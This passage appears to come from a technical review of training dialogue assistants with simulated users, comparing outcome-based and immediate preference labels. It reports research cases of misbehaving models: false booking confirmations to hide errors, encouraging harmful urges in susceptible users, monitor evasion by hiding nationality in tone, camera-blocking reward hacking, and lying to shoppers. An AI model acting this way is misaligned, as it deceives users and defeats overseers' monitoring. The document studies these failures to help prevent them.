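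To test the simulators, Zhu and colleagues had them talk to 14 chatbots with known failure rates among real users. The second column below shows the KL divergence between the kinds of failure that simulated and real users encountered, where lower is better.

| Simulated user | Correlation with real failure rates | Divergence in kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.54 |
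| Fine-tuned on real sessions | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After one round of DIAL | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning brought the overall failure rate close to the real one, but fine-tuning alone wasn't enough to predict which chatbots would fail more. People who knew the simulators' habits picked out the real session 67% of the time after fine-tuning and 55% after three rounds of DIAL, compared with 50% for guessing. These results make the simulator a good tool for testing, but Zhu and colleagues leave its use for training assistants to future work.

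*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, November 2026) starts from psychological theory and represents a patient as a network of causes, such as anxiety leading to difficulty concentrating. An 8-billion-parameter model plays the patient in several conversations with a simulated therapist. Another model then reconstructs the network from each conversation. Conversations whose reconstructed network is closer to the original become the chosen side of DPO pairs, and the others become the rejected side.

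These are whole conversations sampled from scratch, so a patient can lose simply because the therapist never asked about the right symptoms.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the resulting patients. They rated SimAI highest of four simulators for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5, but gave it 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour can seem less consistent. A patient who behaves differently each time may be more lifelike, but the variation is a drawback for preference pairs because it adds noise when two branches are supposed to contain the same person.

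### When the assistant learns to please the simulator

An assistant trained on a simulated user's approval can learn to win approval without helping. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its messages. The researchers kept the best- and worst-rated conversations, marked the assistant's turns in them as good or bad, and trained the model on them with KTO.

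In one environment, the assistant tried to make a booking, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds, the assistant claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another environment, users described urges to drink, steal or become violent, and the assistant learned to encourage those urges because these users rewarded agreement.

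The researchers then made only some of the users in the second environment susceptible. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. *PB-GRPO* gives the assistant similar cues, because it shows the assistant the user's persona and hides only the preference.

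Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy:

- They mixed safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using four versions of the filter. This often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the false confirmations, and the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

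Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after training on user ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, they were the same as the original model's.

Williams and colleagues sampled one conversation from each starting point, without branching. Branching wouldn't have solved the problem, because a false confirmation pleases the same user more than an honest error message does. Reducing the noise could even make matters worse. Suppose the false confirmation earns an average rating of 8 and the honest message 4, and chance gives each rating a standard deviation of 4. The false confirmation wins about 76% of comparisons between single ratings and 98% of comparisons between averages of nine. Averaging makes the labels more consistent, but they favor the false confirmation. For bookings, a developer can check whether the ticket exists instead of asking the user,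 but a conversation about drinking has no such record.

The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the settings were unrealistic. The same behaviours appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the 2026 health-coaching study, the simulated client learned to exploit a weakness in the scoring. The judge's rubric gives a coach only 1 or 2 points for encouraging change if it asks an emotional client about change directly. In tests with the same untrained coach, the share of emotional client turns rose from 13.5% before the adversarial training to 82.5% in round 8. Training rewarded this behavior, but real clients are unlikely to be emotional in four turns out of five. The share had fallen to about half by round 11, which the researchers attribute to the coach learning to handle such turns.

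Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this kind of exploitation by producing the preference pairs once per round and then retraining the discriminator, so that the simulator never optimizes for long against a fixed judge. They also warn that training simulated users for task success makes them more compliant. Li and colleagues recommend validating simulators against real behaviour before training assistants on them, since an assistant may otherwise adapt to the simulator's quirks.

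A developer without access to real users can at least test the assistant with simulated users not used in training, preferably played by a different model. In the health-coaching study, most of the coach's lead over GPT-5.5 disappeared in such a test. Varying the conversation partner during training may also help, as it seemed to in SDPO, though that comparison also involved more data.

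## Judging a branch by its outcome or by its first turn

Once a simulated user can continue both branches of a pair to the end, a developer can give the pair an outcome label by preferring the branch that ended better. For an immediate label, a judge reads only the shared history and the two versions of the turn at the branch point, then picks one.

At turn 3 of the Copenhagen booking, the assistant can search for Friday flights or ask for the day, and the two labels can disagree about which is better. A judge picking the more helpful turn might well choose the search, because it produces flights, while the question only gives the traveller something else to answer. But if both branches continue, the one that asks usually wins.

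*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case from programming. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplies the function immediately, with extra processing the user never requested, and the other first asks about the user's preferences. A helpfulness judge favored the immediate function. A code test gave both responses zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. But when the researchers simulated two or three further turns, the question scored much higher because it led to code that passed every test.

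A judge giving an immediate label sees only the first turn but can still try to predict how useful it will be later. If asked to do this, a judge who notices that the traveller never named a day would probably prefer the question.

### How much a rollout reveals

Suppose one version of a turn leads to success with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and each gets a single rollout. Both succeed or both fail 48% of the time, so those pairs have no preferred response for DPO to train on. The better turn wins 36% of all pairs and the worse one 16%, so the better turn wins 69% of the pairs that aren't ties.

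The earlier formula for the better turn's share of the untied pairs, with success probabilities $p$ and $q$, can also be written as

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the log-odds of success as the reward. Here the log-odds differ by 0.81, so the better turn wins $\sigma(0.81)$, or 69%, of the time. If the reward were the probability of success, the better turn would win only $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, of the time.

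When outcomes are only success or failure, the ranking at least is right, because the better turn wins more than half of the untied pairs, however random the replies are. This guarantee did not apply to the earlier example with outcomes of 10, 1 and 0, where one of two equally good openings lost most of its comparisons.

The scale is distorted, however. DPO on turn pairs with these labels leads towards

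$$\pi(a\mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\left(\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_a$ is the success probability after turn $a$. Near 50%, log-odds change about four times as fast as probabilities, so training behaves as if $\beta$ were a quarter of its nominal size. The effect is stronger near 0% and 100%. Success rates of 55% and 46% give the better turn 59% of the untied pairs. Rates of 99% and 90%, which are also nine points apart, give it 92%, although 89% of those pairs are ties.

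More rollouts reduce ties and wrong labels. In the table, the turn with more successes is preferred, and the true success rates are again 60% and 40%.

| Rollouts per side | Ties | Better turn's share of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 79% |
| 20 | 6% | 92% |

These labels rank the turns more reliably, but they move further from the 55% that matches the ordinary objective. A developer who wants that frequency can draw the winner at random, giving each turn a probability of $\sigma$ applied to its average success minus the other's, so tied turns are equally likely to win. The better turn then wins 55% of the labels, even with single rollouts. But nearly half of the labels favor the worse turn, so the model needs many more pairs to learn which turn is better.

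The squared loss of Gao and colleagues avoids this choice. With single rollouts, the difference in outcome is 1 in 36% of pairs, 0 in 48% and −1 in 16%. The average is 0.2, which equals the difference in success probability between the two turns. Ties are useful here because they are evidence that the two turns are close in value.

### Whose future it is

Rollout results also depend on the model that finishes the conversation. If the current assistant books the right flight only 30% of the time after asking for the day, and guessing Friday is right for 40% of travellers, guessing will score higher than asking.

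Training on such labels can still improve the model. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove that a model that always takes the turn with the highest value under an existing model does at least as well as that model, which they describe as one step of improvement. In the booking example, a later round of rollouts can reverse the preference for guessing, but only if the model has learned by then to use the traveller's answer. Some pairs therefore have to branch after the question, and these become rarer as the model asks fewer questions.

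The problem is greater when the rollouts come from a model other than the one being trained. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the assistant to generate their initial dataset, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. The scores therefore reflect what GPT-4o could do after each response. A second stage of training on the Llama model's own simulated conversations raised its accuracy on mathematics from 15.5% to 16.5% and its pass rate on programming from 12.3% to 13.0%.

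### Scoring a turn by its simulated future

Wu and colleagues score a response by averaging over several simulated continuations. Each continuation $\tau$ receives the score

$$u(\tau) = \text{task score} + \text{engagement score} - \min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. The task score compares the final product with a reference solution, and a language model rates engagement. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, under instructions to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. In the main experiments, each response gets three continuations of at most two further turns. The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen side of a turn pair, and the conversation continues from it.

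The method was tested on editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. BLEU measures the overlap in wording between the finished document and the target.

| Model | Documents, BLEU | Code that passes its tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| The same, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| DPO on the initial dataset | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
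| Further DPO on its own conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Neither baseline had any preference training, so these results don't isolate the effect of looking ahead, but an ablation on the document task does. Models trained on immediate rewards produced worse documents, used more tokens and were less engaging than models trained with a look-ahead of one, two or three turns. Longer look-ahead generally helped, and Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance performance against computation. One of the immediate rewards used the same score as the full method, but without simulating any future turns. No immediate reward came from a judge asked to predict how the conversation would go, so the ablation shows that labels which ignore future turns do worse, but not that a judge needs to see the outcome.

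The individual labels may be quite noisy. In the mathematics dataset, chosen responses scored 0.86 on average and rejected ones 0.55, a gap of 0.32. Some gap is inevitable because the method always labels the higher-scoring response as chosen. If two responses were equally good and each led to a right answer half the time, scoring each on three continuations would produce an average gap of 0.31 by chance. Chance would matter less on very easy or very hard tasks, and the score includes more than accuracy, but the gap by itself is little evidence that the labels reflect real differences in quality.

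The trained model also learned to ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%. Because the simulated users answer patiently, only the length penalty discourages unnecessary questions.

Wu and colleagues had 201 participants write documents with one of three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%, though some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. The study had no assistant trained on immediate rewards, so its results support the method as a whole but don't compare the two kinds of label.

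### Varying the depth

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, compared no look-ahead ($K=0$) with a look-ahead of five messages ($K=5$). Their assistant, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, practices motivational interviewing with patients who smoke or are obese. At each turn it writes several candidates, and the conversation is continued once from each for $K$ messages, alternating between patient and counselor. GPT-3.5 plays the patient and fills in two questionnaires about each conversation, one on satisfaction and one on the working alliance between patient and counselor. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores form a turn pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1, and the conversation continues from the higher-scoring candidate.

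One model trained for seven rounds without look-ahead ($K=0$) and another with it ($K=5$), and each round's model was tested with 96 simulated patients. The untrained model scored 3.45. The model with look-ahead scored higher than the one without it in every round, averaging 3.85 compared with 3.65. It reached its best score, 3.98, in the last round, while the model without look-ahead peaked at 3.78 in the fourth round and fell to 3.57 by the seventh.

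Baruch and colleagues compared the best model of each kind and found a difference of 0.21, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only the difference in the working alliance was significant (p = 0.03). Their tests also treat each model as fixed, and each depth had only one training run, so the tests can't show how much of the difference would recur in another run.

The version without look-ahead is also a weak form of immediate judgment. The questionnaires cover a whole session, with items such as whether the patient learned anything. One more message from the counselor provides little evidence about that, and a one-point change on a single satisfaction question is enough to pass the filter. Five more messages may help mainly because they give the evaluator more of a session to evaluate. A judge told to assess a single counseling turn, as in the 2026 health-coaching study, would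 be a stronger baseline.

### Scores or winners from the same rollouts

In 2024, Gao and colleagues varied more of the design. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model in conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama playing the user. A reward model scored each complete conversation. In some versions, the training pairs covered only the last turn, so no later turns had to be simulated. In others, the two conversations in a pair branched at a random turn and continued to the end. The histories came either from an existing dataset or from the model's own conversations.

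GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original one on 500 test conversations. A win rate above 50% means that training helped.

| Histories | Turn trained | Loss | Average win rate | Win rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last | DPO | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| Dataset | Last | Score difference | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Dataset | Random, played out | DPO | 52.7% | 49.2% |
| Dataset | Random, played out | Score difference | 54.2% | 54.6% |
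| Own | Last | DPO | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Own | Last | Score difference | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Own | Random, played out | Score difference | 56.6% | 58.6% |

With histories from the dataset, fitting score differences instead of winners made no difference on the last turn but added 1.5 points when the conversations continued. This matches the theory, since no reply noise follows the last turn. The evidence is weak, because a win rate from 500 conversations has a standard error of about two points at each turn. Training on earlier turns also helped with either loss, but those versions differ from last-turn training in both the turns they cover and their use of later turns.

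Playing conversations out doesn't always help. In another test, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing dialogues, so the assistant's answers couldn't influence them. With histories from the dataset, training on random turns gave a win rate of 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for training on the last turn. With the model's own histories, the win rates were 79.6% for random turns and 73.4% for the last turn.

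The fixed questions also help test when later turns matter. In *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study which of several language models should answer each message in a conversation. They conclude that judging each choice separately is enough only if the user's later messages don't depend on what came before. Even then, judging an assistant's turns separately may not be enough, because an early mistake stays in the history and can affect its later answers to questions fixed in advance.

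### Rewarding information instead of success

An outcome label requires someone to know what a good outcome is. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, avoid this in film recommendation by measuring how much a turn reduces the assistant's own uncertainty. They stop the conversation after history $h$ and have the assistant write five lists of five films. If $p(r)$ is the share of entries that name film $r$, the uncertainty and the gain from turn $t$ are

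$$H(h) = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r), \qquad I_t = H(h_t) - H(h_{t+1})$$

The entropy measure used for training gives more weight to films near the top of a list. Without that weighting, five identical lists of five films have an entropy of 2.3 bits, and five lists containing 25 different titles have 4.6. The next history $h_{t+1}$ includes the user's reply, so the reward for a turn reflects what the user reveals in response. A second version of the reward measures the reduction in entropy from $h_t$ to the end of the simulated conversation.

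The experiment compares two ways of labeling the same pairs. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote two responses at each turn, and Claude Sonnet 4, playing the user, continued both branches to the end. Bai and colleagues first labeled the pairs with a reward modeled on that of Wu and colleagues, which combines finding the right film, engagement and length. They then relabeled the pairs by entropy and trained again. The table shows how often the assistant recommended the right film in simulated conversations, and how many turns it took.

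| Labels for DPO | INSPIRED | Turns | ReDial | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.5% | 3.37 | 25.4% | 2.94 |
| Success, engagement and length | 26.6% | 3.12 | 30.0% | 2.86 |
| Entropy reduction after one reply | 27.9% | 3.07 | 31.6% | 2.75 |
| Entropy reduction by the end | 27.0% | 3.05 | 32.8% | 2.74 |

INSPIRED has only 99 test conversations, so the best entropy label's lead there amounts to little more than one conversation. On ReDial, which has 1,036, the lead is about 29 conversations. Looking ahead to the end of the conversation beat looking one reply ahead on ReDial but not on INSPIRED.

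The rollout statistics suggest why a label without access to the right film did better than one that includes it. If each branch finds the film 25% of the time, both find it or both miss it in 63% of pairs. In those pairs, the label that includes the film depends only on the engagement rating and the length, and engagement ratings differ little. In one example, two responses received 0.9 and 0.8 for engagement, while their entropy reductions were 1.73 and 0.73 bits.

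However, an assistant can become more confident in a wrong answer. In the Copenhagen booking, the Friday search at turn 3 returns three Friday flights, and the assistant will probably recommend one of them. Its uncertainty falls sharply, but it has settled on the wrong day. Asking the user also lowers uncertainty, but perhaps by less, since several Thursday flights remain possible until the assistant searches. The problem is milder for Bai and colleagues' film assistants because their simulated users know which film they want and can correct a wrong suggestion.

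### Plans that a judge cannot see

Immediate labels take much less work. With Wu and colleagues' settings, scoring one response takes up to 12 simulated messages and three evaluations, while an immediate judge reads one turn. Immediate labels can also be less noisy. If two turns have success rates of 60% and 40%, comparing one rollout from each gives a tie about half the time, and is otherwise slightly less accurate than a judge who picks the better turn 70% of the time. But a judge who favors answering over asking questions will tend to make the same mistake throughout the dataset, whereas luck in rollouts varies from pair to pair.

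Farquhar and colleagues add a safety argument. An assistant trained on outcomes may learn a multi-turn plan that scores well even though nobody wants it and no single turn looks wrong. They call this multi-step reward hacking. For instance, an assistant might open by warning a traveller that hardly any flights are left, so that she later rates a poor flight highly. Training on that rating reinforces the warning too. A judge who sees only the warning has no reason to prefer it to an honest opening.

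Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the model to choose each turn by

$$\pi(h_t) = \arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(h_t,a) + r^A(h_t,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the turn will be later. Rewards from later turns don't count towards this choice. The overseer can plan far ahead, but must not base the approval on what actually happened after the turn. The model then has an incentive to make a turn look good to the overseer, but none to prepare for a reward at a later turn.

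Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

- A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness, not how thorough they were. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and code that passed them but failed on better ones. MONA earned less measured reward but produced better code.
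- The same kind of model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't notice. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
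- In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game after one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in both boxes. MONA taught it to push in one.

In a further test on the loans, Farquhar and colleagues kept the short-sighted training but replaced the overseer's prediction with a rollout, in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision. The hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. A turn pair with an outcome label has the same structure. The loss covers only one turn, but the label rewards that turn's effect on the simulated user and on the model that finished the conversation. Limiting the loss to one turn therefore doesn't provide MONA's protection if the label still comes from the outcome. Agent Q's mixed value, which averages rollouts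 with a model's ranking, would keep part of this incentive.

The experiments don't show that good approval is easy to obtain. In one of the loan runs, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, and the results hardly changed. The model seldom mentioned nationality anyway, so the absence of later rewards probably mattered more than the approval did. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single turn, so in the programming task the model could still write code that looked up the expected answers.

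### What immediate judgment costs

A model trained with MONA can learn only strategies whose steps the overseer recognizes as useful. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. The limitation may matter little for a booking assistant, since a competent judge can see why asking for a missing date is useful. It would matter more in negotiation or counseling, where even experts disagree about what a remark will lead to.

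An agent may behave as intended less often with a learned overseer than with a perfect one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) revisited the grid world. In the original data, the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of games. The agent trained using MONA with ideal approval never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking. The best agent still didn't hack, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to either hack or behave as intended. Training such a classifier also requires examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognize one.

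*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that immediate ratings themselves encourage deception. Its chatbot advises shoppers who can't see the products' features. If a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and no model has it, the shopper is happier to be told that two do, and learns the truth only after buying one. Training on ratings that a simulated shopper gave before learning the result raised satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to shoppers. Training on ratings given after a simulated purchase raised both.

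Liang and colleagues confirmed this with 200 people, using two Llama-3-8B models, one trained with DPO on each kind of rating. Utility ranges from −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement to 1 for the cheapest one that does, and buying nothing counts as 0.

| Ratings used in training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | Utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
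| Before the result | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Farquhar and colleagues reply that false claims of this kind are single-turn hacks, which better oversight can address, and that outcome-based ratings bring back multi-turn hacks. The shopper also couldn't see the product data. A judge who could would have rejected the claim about 8K resolution without simulating a purchase.

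Much of the disagreement depends on whether the assistant can influence the outcome that decides the label. In the shopping experiment, the chatbot can talk someone into buying a television but can't change its resolution, so simulating the purchase exposes the lie. In the loan experiment, the frozen model reads the summary before deciding, so the summary can influence its decision. If a booking succeeds when the traveller accepts the order, the assistant can gain by persuading her that she doesn't need to be at Thursday's dinner. That persuasion gains it nothing if the ticket must instead match a goal written down before the conversation began.
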